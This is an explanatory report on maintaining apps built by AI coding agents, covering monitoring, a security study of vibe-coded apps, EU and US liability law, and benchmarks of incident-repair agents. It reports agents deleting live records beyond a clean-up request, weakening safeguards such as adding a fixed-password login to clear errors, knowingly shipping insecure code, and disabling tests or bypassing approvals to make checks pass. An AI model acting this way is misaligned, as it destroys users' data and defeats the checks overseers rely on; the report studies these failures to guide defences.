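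After the agent deleted every appointment on the Friday, the salon's empty calendar still loaded all weekend, so a check that the page loads would not have caught the failure. A check on the calendar's contents could have. If the salon normally has about 90 appointments in the coming week, a rule could text the owner whenever the number falls below 40. She would have learned of the deletion within minutes instead of after 64 hours. But someone has to write that rule, and switch it off before the Christmas closure to avoid false alarms.

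An error log is the app's record of what went wrong. When the card processor rejects a deposit, a well-made app writes a line with the time, the action and the reason, such as "invalid access token". A programmer could quickly find the cause from that line. But Jha et al. warn that AI-written logging code may record entire requests, including access tokens and personal data. An owner who emails the log to a freelancer could be giving away her customers' details and access to her accounts.

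An alert is a rule that sends a particular person a message when a check fails or a log entry appears, for example a text if five payments fail within an hour.

A backup that never starts produces no error message, so the backup program should send a short message to a monitoring service each time it finishes. The service alerts the owner if no message has arrived by a set time, such as 1 a.m. The message should include the size of the copy, because a backup of an empty database also finishes successfully. An owner who downloads her copies by hand can set a weekly reminder on her phone instead.

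The registration of the web address, the payment card and some access tokens expire on known dates, so the owner can track them without software, on a wall calendar.

Security updates are harder. Most apps include packages, which are ready-made code that other people maintain. When somebody finds a security flaw in a package, its maintainers usually publish a corrected version, but the salon's app may keep the old version until someone updates it. Someone also has to test the app afterwards, because the new version may work slightly differently.

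An agent could watch some of these signals if the owner set it to run automatically. Otherwise the outcome depends on who gets the message.

| Signal | If nobody reads it | If the owner reads it but cannot interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| The booking page does not load | Customers discover the outage and may book elsewhere | She can still take bookings by phone while she looks for help |
| The log contains "invalid access token" | Deposits go uncollected until someone compares the bookings with the bank account | She may have the agent rewrite the payment page when the token only needs replacing |
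| The backup program sends no message | The newest copy gets older every night | She may think the live data is gone and restore an old copy over it |
| A web address is about to expire | The app goes offline | She may take the notice for a scam |
| A package has a security flaw | The app keeps running with a flaw that attackers can look up | She may approve an update that breaks the booking page |

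The outside check is the most useful of these for an owner without training, because she can act on it without knowing the cause. To act on the log entry or the backup warning, she would have to guess the cause, and a wrong guess could leave her worse off than waiting.

Too many alerts could make the salon owner less likely to notice a failure. Jha et al. describe approval fatigue, in which people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's changes examine each one less carefully, and they note that warnings become less effective with repetition. Similarly, if the owner gets twenty alerts a week and nineteen are harmless, she will probably stop opening them.

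### Flaws that set off no alarm

An app that doesn't check passwords can still load quickly, log no errors and take bookings as usual, so nobody using it normally would notice the flaw. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, June 2026) looked for flaws of this kind in apps made with Claude Code or Lovable.

The researchers searched GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and found 74,800 projects with traces left by the two tools. After removing trivial projects and tutorials, they kept only those in which an agent had produced the first version, at least 90% of the recorded changes and at least 90% of the lines of code. That left 9,041 apps. About 11% were live on the internet, and they picked 200 live web apps at random to audit.

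Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every app twice, using two sets of security instructions. Merging the duplicate reports left 2,125 suspected flaws. Another agent then tried to show that an attacker could exploit each one, and two of the researchers examined those that remained. They counted a flaw only if both agreed it was exploitable.

They confirmed 1,186 flaws in 182 of the 200 apps (91%) and rated two thirds of the flaws critical or high. In 64% of the apps, people could see or do things they weren't authorized to. One live app, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information. In 54%, outside text could run as a command or as part of a page, and 51.5% had faulty login or identity checks. Security logging was deficient in 28.5%, so some of those apps' owners might have no usable record of a break-in.

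The researchers also traced how each flaw came about.

| How the flaw arose | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent missed a security rule that nobody had mentioned | 658 | It inserted text from outside into a page without making it safe |
| The agent designed the app for a demonstration | 174 | It "encrypted" login tokens in a way that anyone can reverse |
| The agent applied a safeguard to only part of the app | 110 | It added an access check but left 11 older functions open |
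| The agent weakened a safeguard to clear an error | 100 | It added a second way to log in, with a fixed password |
| The agent left a necessary step to the user | 72 | It assumed that the user would keep backup files private |
| The agent postponed a task and never returned to it | 50 | It left the password check for later |
| The agent relied on something that does not exist | 13 | It called an imaginary encryption function |
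| The agent followed an unsafe instruction | 9 | It hid a secret key with a simple letter-shifting cipher |

In the backup example, the app exported its database to files, and the agent's design relied on the user to keep them off GitHub. The user published them there, including people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. Every call to the nonexistent encryption function failed, but the agent had also written error handling that let the app keep running without effective encryption, so an outside check would have passed.

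The study counts security flaws, so it gives no rate for outages or lost data. It covers only apps whose code is public, and some of their makers were probably programmers. In its background data, half of the 9,041 apps had their last recorded change within about eight days of their first, and 85% within 90 days. Some were presumably new when the researchers collected them, but the pattern fits software that people build quickly and then leave unmaintained.

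Deng and colleagues see a mismatch between responsibility and ability. The agent does most of the design and programming, but with many agents the user is still responsible for design quality, security review, deployment and maintenance. This is their interpretation, since the study did not compare contracts, but Lovable's terms fit it closely.

### Blocking a release instead of warning about it

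To find out what reduces the flaws, Deng and colleagues chose 70 of them and restored each app's code to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent to rebuild the same feature three times under each of eight conditions. The original flaw came back in 434 of the 1,680 attempts.

| Condition | Attempts in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Short request from a non-expert | 25.7% |
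| Same request, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Same request, with added security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| Same request, plus "review your changes" | 23.8% |
| Same request, plus "write well-structured code" | 22.9% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 45.7% |
| Short request, weaker model | 39.5% |
| Short request, stronger model | 26.2% |

The salon owner can add "ready for production" to a request without understanding anything about security. Asking the agent to review its own work made a difference of only four attempts in 210, which could easily be chance. The detailed request did worst, apparently because the agent followed the specification more literally and used less judgement. An owner who copies technical instructions from a forum without understanding them may therefore make her app less safe. The percentages do not apply to ordinary requests,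 because the researchers chose cases where an agent had already gone wrong once.

In 90 of the 434 attempts in which the flaw returned, the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but produced the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or comment attached.

Deng and colleagues therefore propose that an unresolved risk should stop the release. Suppose the salon's agent builds a staff login and leaves a note in the code that the password check still has to be added. Normally the app would go live anyway, and the owner would never open the file containing the note. Under the proposal, the publishing step would detect the unfinished login and keep the app offline until the agent had completed it. They also want agents to confirm before release that secret files are excluded and no default passwords remain. The owner would not have to understand the warning, because the unsafe app would never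 reach her customers.

False alarms are one difficulty. Later checks did not confirm 939 (44%) of the 2,125 suspected flaws in the study. If a platform blocked releases on the first audit alone, it would often stop an owner for no good reason, and she couldn't tell which blocks were mistaken. At the basketball club, a mistaken block could have delayed an urgent repair until after the game. Blocks would work best for faults that a program can test reliably, such as a login that accepts any password.

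The agent must also be unable to remove the block. Jha et al. point out that people under time pressure ask agents to make a failing check pass, and that an agent may do so by disabling the tests or bypassing an approval. The platform would have to enforce the rule separately, much as Replit now prevents its agent from writing to the production database. A check at release can find only the problems that exist that day, so the salon would still need someone to notice when its security certificate expires six months later.

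### Approval without review

Companies that handle other firms' data often have to show an auditor how they control changes to their software. Two common benchmarks are ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, a US framework for auditing service companies. Jha et al. say both are generally based on the assumption that people write, review and approve changes, but they quote neither document in support, so this is an informed reading rather than an audit finding.

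The assumption becomes less reliable as agents gain autonomy. Jha et al. rank autonomy from level 0 to level 5. At level 3, a person supervises the session and approves risky steps. At level 4, the person approves only the finished result, and at level 5, the agent starts maintenance work by itself within set limits. Programmers may move up these levels as they come to trust an agent, but the salon owner started at level 4 because she could never have judged the individual steps.

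Suppose she sells her booking app to other salons, and a large chain asks for proof that someone reviews every change. She can produce a list of the times she clicked "Approve", which proves that she agreed to the changes, but nobody may have examined them. Jha et al. suggest keeping records that trace each change to its origin, which would at least show the chain what the agent did. Jha et al. leave open who should answer for a flaw that no person looked at. For people who build apps entirely through conversation, they recommend secure defaults and automatic checks before publication, similar to what Deng and colleagues propose.

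### Access and control

*You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (Feng, Damevski and colleagues, August 2026) disputes the claim, often made by platforms and commentators, that AI has democratized software. It calls the present "the least democratized time in software's history". The paper separates access, the ability to produce software, from control, which includes the ability to inspect, judge and maintain it. It argues that AI has widened access while control has become more concentrated among people who understand software and the few companies that own the models and data centres. Users have to rent the model and cannot repair it, and it may refuse a task.

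The evidence for this broad claim is one panel discussion at Oregon State University on 17 April 2026, and Feng and colleagues do not claim that it generalizes. The panellists were academics and an engineering director from the chip company NVIDIA, so the panel did not include an owner without technical training.

The distinction is sound, but the historical claim goes too far. Before agents, the salon owner would probably have rented a booking service, and she could not have inspected or repaired that either. She now has more control, since she can change how her calendar works whenever she likes. But she gave up the booking company's staff, who would have monitored the service and been called out when it failed.

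Feng and colleagues also draw on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in 1985 that programming means building a theory, a mental model of why a system is the way it is. When a programmer maintains an app, the programmer has that model. The salon owner knows what she asked for but not why the agent stored the deposits as it did, and an agent she uses to fix the deposits next year will have to work out the reason from the code.

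### Apps left behind inside companies

In a larger firm, the employee who asked for an app may be the only person who even knows what it is for, and that employee can change jobs. The IT department often inherits the app. In October 2026 the research company Censuswide surveyed 200 senior AI decision-makers and IT leaders at large UK businesses about the costs of such apps. Appian, which commissioned the survey, sells software for building and automating business processes, so it competes with the tools that employees use to make their own apps. Its press release, *New Survey Uncovers an "Aloneware" Crisis* (2026), uses "aloneware" for apps that people build alone and others then struggle to understand or maintain.

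In the survey, 79% of respondents said they spend at least a tenth of their innovation budget on isolated applications, according to Business Quarter's *AI software development creates mounting maintenance costs* (2026). This spending covers development and integration as well as maintenance and repair, so the figure does not show what upkeep alone costs. Of the respondents, 71% said that AI-assisted apps were quicker to build but took longer to bring into production. Some of that extra time may be well spent on security tests.

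Shepherd (2026) reports in *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion* that 96% of respondents thought AI-built apps would add to their organization's technical debt. More than half expected deployment, support and maintenance to take at least 20% of the innovation budget within two years.

The survey collected estimates and predictions, and nobody audited the budgets. The respondents also work in the part of the company that receives the repair bills. A sales team whose app saves it ten hours a week might disagree about whether the cost was worthwhile, but the survey did not include one.

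For example, a sales manager builds an app that turns the company's price list into quotes for customers. The app reads the list through her work account and sends error alerts to her mailbox. When she leaves the company, IT closes her account, as it does for everyone who leaves. The app can no longer fetch new prices, so it keeps using the last ones it loaded, and its alerts go to a mailbox that no longer exists.

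The quotes still look normal. In June, finance finds that profits on new orders have fallen and traces the problem to three months of outdated prices. It calls IT, which has never heard of the app. Before IT can change anything, it has to find out which platform hosts the app, who can log in and where the data is. Business Quarter describes the same kind of dependence on undocumented assumptions and one employee's knowledge. Sales benefited from the app, but the cost of the bad quotes appears in finance's figures, and IT pays for the repair.

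In this example, the app's monitoring detected the fault and sent the alerts. If the alerts had gone to a shared sales address, somebody might have asked about them in March.

A small firm has no IT department to take over an app. If the salon's receptionist had built the booking system under her own email address and left on bad terms, the owner might not be able to log in, and would then have to recover the account before looking for a backup.

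## What the law requires of owners and platforms

A contract between an owner and a platform can determine who pays in a dispute over lost data, but it cannot release the owner from legal duties to the people whose data the app holds.

A hypothetical eye clinic in Budapest has six employees. Its owner, an eye doctor, has an agent build a booking app on an app-building platform, and the clinic starts using it on 14 December 2026. The app holds the names, phone numbers and appointments of 800 patients. Of these patients, 120 come every few weeks for injections that slow a disease of the retina, and they can lose some of their sight if an injection is delayed for long. On the evening of 18 January 2027, the owner asks the agent to clear out cancelled bookings. The agent instead deletes every patient's record and appointment, and the clinic has no independent copy. The receptionist finds the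 empty calendar at 8 a.m. the next day.

### Who answers for the patients' data

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2016), usually called the GDPR, sets the clinic's main duties. It places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (any information about an identifiable person). A processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf, has fewer. The clinic is the controller because it decided to keep its patients' appointments in an app. The platform is normally its processor, and a hosting provider or model company that handles the data for the platform is a sub-processor.

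The clinic was a controller regardless of its owner's technical knowledge. A dog-grooming salon in the EU would be one too, since it keeps its customers' names and phone numbers. The agent is neither controller nor processor, because only people and organisations can have those roles.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to protect personal data to a level that suits the risk, taking cost and available technology into account. The measures it lists include the ability to recover the data "in a timely manner" after an incident. They also include a process for regularly testing whether the safeguards work, which a restore test does for backups.

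The GDPR does not define "timely". A salon might reasonably take a day to restore its calendar, but a clinic with injections due that morning has much less time. The clinic's recovery time objective is partly a legal matter, because a regulator can ask why the owner thought it was short enough.

He would also need evidence. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach does not by itself prove that the safeguards were inadequate, but that the controller has to prove they were appropriate if someone sues. A dated note of last month's restore test would help the clinic prove this much more than an assumption that the platform kept backups.

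### When lost data counts as a reportable breach

The GDPR's definition of a data breach includes a breach of security that leads to accidental destruction or loss of data, so the clinic may have had one even though no outsider saw any records. The owner could argue that the agent didn't breach security because it used a valid login, but this argument is weak because Article 32 lists accidental loss and destruction among the risks that security has to address.

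The controller must notify the data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The clinic therefore has until Friday morning. It can send what it knows by then and add the rest later. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it does not report.

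| What happened at the clinic | Record it | Tell the regulator | Tell the patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the page with the opening hours | No | No | No |
| Appointments vanished overnight, and staff restored them all before opening | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| The calendar was empty for two days, but staff phoned everyone from a printed list | Yes | Probably | Only if the delay endangered someone's treatment |
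| Every record is gone and injections are falling due | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row describes the clinic's situation, and the deleted records held the phone numbers it needs to warn patients. When contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, Article 34, as given in Eduverse's *Security of processing and breach notification*, requires the controller to make "a public communication or similar measure" instead. The clinic could put a notice on its door and website. That is a poor way to reach people with failing eyesight, so the staff would also have to look for phone numbers in old invoices and emails.

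The 72-hour deadline starts when the owner becomes aware of the deletion, not when it happens. An owner who first opens the calendar a week later has not yet missed the deadline, but the regulator could treat the week without noticing as a separate security failure.

These rules may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving organisations 96 hours to report a breach to the regulator, and requiring a report only when the risk to people is high. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its own negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Council's position would extend deadlines and change which breaches organisations must report, but no obligation had changed by 3 November, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The eye clinic would probably have to report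 its loss even under the Commission's version, because its patients could lose their sight.

### Why an agent's mistake does not excuse the owner

A patient harmed by a clinic's breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from the clinic. The clinic avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. The owner would naturally argue that he asked the agent to delete cancelled bookings and it deleted the others against his wishes.

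Juris, a German legal publisher, tried a similar defence after it kept sending advertising to a lawyer who had objected. It blamed an employee who had not followed its instructions. In *GP v juris* (2024), the Court of Justice held that this was not enough to escape liability, because a controller has to make sure that people under its authority follow its instructions. An AI agent is not an employee, so the ruling applies only by analogy. But it would be odd to hold a clinic liable when a receptionist ignores instructions and not when software that it chose and allowed to delete records acts against them.

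The platform may share the liability. Under the GDPR, a processor must pay compensation if it broke its own duties, such as the security duty in Article 32, or acted outside the controller's instructions. The clinic would argue that deleting live appointments went beyond its request to remove cancelled ones. The platform would answer that the clinic ordered a clean-up and gave the agent the access to do it. Courts will have to decide how to read an instruction that a language model has misinterpreted. If both are responsible for the same harm, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

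Regulators can also fine a controller or processor for poor security or for failing to make a required report. The maximum is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but fines must be proportionate, so a clinic with six employees could expect a far smaller one.

### What a platform's data agreement changes

The GDPR requires a written contract between controller and processor. If the clinic used Lovable, that contract would be Lovable's *Data Processing Agreement*. Under the version dated June 2025, the customer is the controller and is "solely responsible" for duties that include backing up personal data.

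An annex to the same agreement lists Lovable's own measures, including continuous backups of all production data stores, copies in several locations and regular restore tests. The recovery time objective is under four hours and the recovery point objective is under one hour, which would suit an eye clinic well. But the backups that Lovable's customers can restore themselves are daily. The annex may therefore cover disasters at Lovable itself, much as Railway's disaster backups did at Railway, and not a customer's mistaken deletion.

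The clinic could argue that the annex binds Lovable anyway, because the clause on customers' backups does not limit Lovable's own security duties. Even if that argument succeeded, the agreement would still exclude liability for lost or corrupted data as far as the law allows.

Before that, the clinic would have to explain why it used Lovable at all. The agreement and Lovable's terms of service both restrict health data, which the clinic may not upload without Lovable's written consent. An appointment for an eye injection reveals a patient's condition, so the clinic's calendar almost certainly counts as health data.

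The agreement is confusing for other owners. Under its terms, personal information about an app's end users is "neither required nor expected" for normal use, and customers should not supply it without a written agreement. But an annex includes end users among the people whose data Lovable handles, and a booking app, for example, cannot take bookings without people's names.

Lovable promises to notify the customer within 72 hours of confirming a breach, but the agreement defines a breach as a failure of Lovable's security. If the clinic's own agent deleted the records with the clinic's permission, Lovable might conclude that its security had not failed and send nothing. So the owner can't rely on Lovable to tell him that his own 72 hours have begun. If Lovable helps with a breach, it may charge for tailored work beyond eight hours.

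### The new Product Liability Directive

Liability under data protection law depends on whether the clinic and the platform met their duties, but under product liability law a manufacturer has to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this rule to software, whether it runs on the user's device or through the cloud.

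The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that a correction moved the date by a day. The clinic first used its app on 14 December, so the rules cover it. It is less clear whether they cover the platform, because its customers were using it long before the cutoff. But the Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, so a major update could bring the platform under the new rules.

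The Directive takes effect through national laws, which each country had to adopt by 9 December. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, and twelve others had drafts. Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg and Malta had made no known public progress. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot use the Directive directly against a private company. The Budapest clinic's patients do not have that problem, because Hungary's parliament adopted its law in December 2025.

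Only individuals, not companies, can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed data. They cannot claim for data that anyone uses professionally.

| Who suffered the loss | What was lost | Claim under the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic, as a company | Appointments and income | None |
| The owner, if he trades in his own name | Appointments and income | None |
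| A patient | The record of an appointment | None |
| A patient | Sight, because an injection came too late | Possible |
| A retired man with a family-tree app | Years of private research | Possible, unless a backup restores it at no cost |

An owner who trades in his own name is a natural person, but his appointment records are professional data, and even partial professional use rules out a claim for data. If the retired man also sold printed family trees from the same database, he would lose his claim for the data. The rule for physical property excludes only things used exclusively for work. If a defective product destroyed a laptop he used both privately and for these sales, he could still claim for the laptop.

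The preamble to the Directive gives two reasons for excluding professional data. The Directive is meant to compensate human beings, and covering such data could lead to an excessive number of lawsuits. The second concern is understandable, since almost every business now depends on data and one failure at a large hosting provider could produce thousands of claims. But the exclusion is harsh on small owners. A hospital group can negotiate its contract with a platform and have a lawyer check its insurance, while a salon or a six-person clinic accepts the standard terms and cannot use the Directive to claim for lost professional data.

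The Directive protects private owners because a contract cannot exclude or cap liability under it. The retired man could recover the cost of restoring his research regardless of the platform's terms. A working backup would preserve his family tree, leaving him little or nothing to claim.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

To claim compensation, a patient who loses her sight has to identify a manufacturer, and the clinic itself may be one. The Directive's definition includes anyone who has a product designed or manufactured, and anyone who develops one for their own use. The clinic fits both descriptions because it had the app made and then used it in its business, so an eye doctor who has never seen the code could be liable as a software manufacturer.

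The platform could count as a manufacturer in two ways. It supplies its own software, which is a product. Its agent also wrote the clinic's app, so the patient could argue that the platform developed that too. The platform would compare itself to a saw-maker, who is not the manufacturer of the tables customers build with the saw. The comparison is imperfect because the platform's agent chose the app's design and the platform hosts the finished app.

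The company that makes the agent may also be liable, because the Directive treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. If its agent is part of the platform's product and makes that product defective, the patient can claim from either company. A hosting provider may be liable too, since the definition of a component includes a digital service that the product needs in order to work.

She would still have to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. A court must consider the needs of the intended users, which helps her if the platform advertised its agent to people without technical knowledge and then let it delete medical appointments with no way to restore them. A warning to check the agent's work cannot make an otherwise unsafe product safe. Unexpected behaviour by the agent also does not excuse a manufacturer whose design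 allowed it.

Proving the cause would be difficult, because her eyesight might have worsened anyway. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. She does not have to explain how the AI works. She can also ask the court to order disclosure of evidence, such as the agent's logs.

If the injured person wins a claim against the clinic, the clinic can seek the money from the platform or the agent's maker. But the ban on liability caps protects only the injured person, and national law governs claims between businesses. The clinic might have to pay her in full and recover only a year's subscription fees from the platform.

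The EU has no liability law specific to AI. The Commission proposed one in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that existing rules were enough. For now, a clinic that wants compensation for its own lost income can rely only on its contract and national law.

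### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on secure software, mostly concerns weaknesses that attackers could exploit, not backups. It applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include apps and computer programs. Their reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

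A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), the final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within one month.

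The Act's main security requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products with secure default settings, handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates. They will also have to protect stored data against changes the user has not authorised.

Whether the Act applies depends on how people get the software. A program that they download is a product, and the Act also covers the online services that the manufacturer provides to make it work. It generally doesn't cover software that people use only through a web browser. The clinic's patients book on a website, so its app is probably not covered. The browser version of an app-building platform is probably not covered either. If the clinic offered a downloadable phone app, it might have to meet a manufacturer's duties that nobody on its staff understands.

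Lovable's desktop program is a clearer case, because customers install it and its agent can change and delete their files. From December 2027, if the agent deleted files outside the folders it had permission to use, the person who lost them could cite the requirement on unauthorised changes. But the clinic's owner had given the agent access to the records. A mistaken deletion by an agent with valid access involves no vulnerability in the usual sense, and the Act does not require anyone to back up the clinic's calendar.

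### Why the AI Act's oversight duty rarely applies

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An owner without technical staff could find that hard.

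A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that already has to meet safety rules, such as a lift or a toy, or if it serves a purpose on the Act's list. The listed purposes fall in areas that include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A booking calendar is on neither list. Although an AI agent wrote it, the calendar may not be an AI system, because it may only follow fixed rules. The agent is certainly an AI system, but general programming is not a listed purpose either. An AI system that the clinic used to rank job applicants would be high-risk, but the agent is not, even though it can delete 800 patients' records and a mistake could cause someone to lose their sight.

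The Act thus classifies systems mainly by their purpose. Jha et al. found in their survey of security research that risks rise with an agent's operational authority, or what it has permission to do. By that measure, an agent that can delete the clinic's database would need much more oversight than one that can only read it. Lawmakers had reasons to start from purpose, because an unfair hiring system can harm someone without deleting anything. But as a result, the Act does not require oversight of the agents that caused most of the losses in 2025 and 2026.

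The high-risk rules are not yet in force. An amending regulation postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, as Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports. The timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, is now:

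| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems with a listed purpose |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

### The same clinic in the United States

In Ohio, the clinic would have a more explicit duty to keep backups. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, applies to most healthcare providers that bill insurers electronically and to companies that handle patient records for them. It requires them to have plans for keeping "retrievable exact copies" of electronic health information, for restoring lost data and for working during an emergency.

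Testing these plans is "addressable" under the rule, which means the clinic must do it if doing so is reasonable and appropriate. If it is not, the clinic must document why and adopt an equivalent measure where one is reasonable. An owner who skips restore tests because he does not know how to run one has not met this requirement.

A platform that stores patient records must also sign a contract accepting its own duties under HIPAA. Lovable's restriction covers these records too, so the Ohio clinic could not lawfully keep its calendar on the platform without written consent.

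HIPAA's rules on breach notification are narrower than the GDPR's. They apply when someone improperly obtains, sees, uses or discloses health information. If the agent only deletes the records and nobody else sees them, the clinic has probably broken the rule on backups without having a breach to report. The salon has neither duty, because dogs' records are not protected health information.

US courts generally enforce liability caps between businesses, even in standard terms that the smaller business could not negotiate. A business can argue that a cap is unconscionable, or grossly unfair, but courts accept this argument less readily from businesses than from consumers. State law sets some limits on these caps. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a company monitoring a New York skyscraper's fire alarms failed to pass on a warning, and the state's highest court held that a cap does not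 protect a grossly negligent company. California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury.

Those exceptions would seldom help an owner whose database was deleted. The owner would have to show, for example, that the platform knew its agent was destroying customers' data and recklessly let it continue. A deletion caused by one misunderstood request looks more like an ordinary mistake, and the cap would usually still apply.

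The SAFE AI Act, a proposed US federal law, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If a clinic's AI agent loses a patient's appointment, the patient seems to be a third party, but the clinic may not be. If courts read "third parties" to exclude customers, the contract would still determine who bears the clinic's own losses.

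### Insurance and disputes

Insurance could cover some of the losses that the law leaves with the owner. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and professional policies against the Directive's wider scope, which includes data loss. That advice is mainly for firms that might have to compensate others. It also applies to the clinic, which may count as a manufacturer, but the clinic needs cover for its own loss as well.

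A cyber insurance policy that pays after "unauthorised access" might not cover an agent that used the clinic's own login. If a policy covers accidental deletion by employees, it may be unclear whether an agent counts as an employee. An insurer may also refuse to pay if the owner stated on the application form that he kept tested backups but did not. Before buying a policy, the owner can ask the insurer in writing whether it covers data deleted by an AI agent with valid access.

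Court records will show only some of the outcomes of such disputes. Many customers' contracts send claims to arbitration, which is usually private. For most disputes outside data protection law, Lovable can choose between courts in Delaware and arbitration in London. Owners also have little reason to bring a claim when they can recover at most a few hundred dollars. Product liability cases should eventually be better documented, because the Directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and the Commission to collect them in a public database.

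### Duties and remaining gaps

| Duty | Who has it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to restore personal data, and test the safeguards (GDPR) | Owner and platform | No fixed recovery time, and no protection for data that is not personal |
| Report a risky loss of personal data within 72 hours (GDPR) | Owner | The time runs only once somebody notices |
| Compensate people for injury or lost private data (Product Liability Directive) | Manufacturers, possibly including the owner | Businesses' data and lost income |
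| Report exploited flaws now, and meet security requirements from December 2027 (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturers of software products | Most browser-based apps, and mistaken deletions with valid access |
| Provide human oversight from December 2027 (AI Act) | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Booking apps and general programming agents |
| Keep backup and recovery plans (HIPAA) | US healthcare providers and their contractors | All other businesses |
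| Pay for models' unintended actions against third parties (SAFE AI Act) | AI developers | Only a draft, and may not cover customers |

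## Whether AI agents can monitor and restore software themselves

Contracts and laws seldom compensate an owner for lost data, so she gains more from preventing a loss or reversing it quickly. An AI agent might do both. If it can build the salon's booking app in a weekend, it may also be able to monitor the app overnight and repair it before the groomers arrive. It wouldn't have to match a skilled administrator to be useful, because the salon has no technical staff and its calendar stayed empty for 64 hours before anyone noticed.

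### From alert to repair

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft and the start-up Resolve AI among the companies that already sell agents for monitoring and restoring software. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.

Suppose the salon's card processor has issued a new access token and cancelled the old one, so customers can't pay their deposits. An incident-handling agent would normally take these steps:

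1. **Alert.** A monitoring rule detects five failed payments in an hour and starts the agent.
2. **Diagnosis.** The agent reads the error log, finds "invalid access token" beside each failure and checks what else changed that day.
3. **Proposed fix.** It suggests putting the new token into the app's settings.
4. **Approval.** It waits for a person to agree before it changes the live app.
5. **Verification.** It makes a test payment, watches the next few real ones and reports the result.

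An agent that waits for an alert does nothing about a failure that triggers none, such as the salon's empty calendar.

The alternative is to run the agent at fixed intervals, as Tian and colleagues did every two minutes. Their highest-scoring setup used $0.72 of AI model time in 90 minutes, or about $350 a month if run continuously. Checking a quiet app would cost less, and using ordinary monitoring to start the agent only when something breaks would cost less still. In *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a test of 20 outages, a repair attempt cost an average of $0.81 to $6.27, depending on the model.

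### Tests on live outages

Researchers test these agents by deliberately breaking a running app. According to Fu and colleagues, two benchmarks from early 2025 used different criteria for a successful repair. AIOpsLab required every service to be running afterwards, and ITBench required the alert to have cleared. Both criteria were lenient, since the salon's app would have met them even with an empty calendar.

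*SREGym* (2026) scores diagnosis and repair separately. Tian and colleagues report best results of 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair. Repair can score higher because an agent may clear a fault, by restarting a service, for example, without knowing what caused it.

Fu and colleagues set a stricter standard. They broke a workplace chat app, an online shop and a business-management system, and gave each agent an hour to make a repair. A repair passed only if the app handled new traffic normally, the fix survived a restart or a repeat of whatever had triggered the fault, and the agent left protected data and unrelated settings alone. In 3,000 trials of ten models, the best setup, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of the time. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so today's best result may be higher.

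The agents often acted quickly, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials they carried out every action in the reference solution, but 672 of those trials failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the app had recovered, often with duplicate records or a backlog remaining. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, for example by changing a setting again after getting it right. Giving the models more time to reason helped little. The pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

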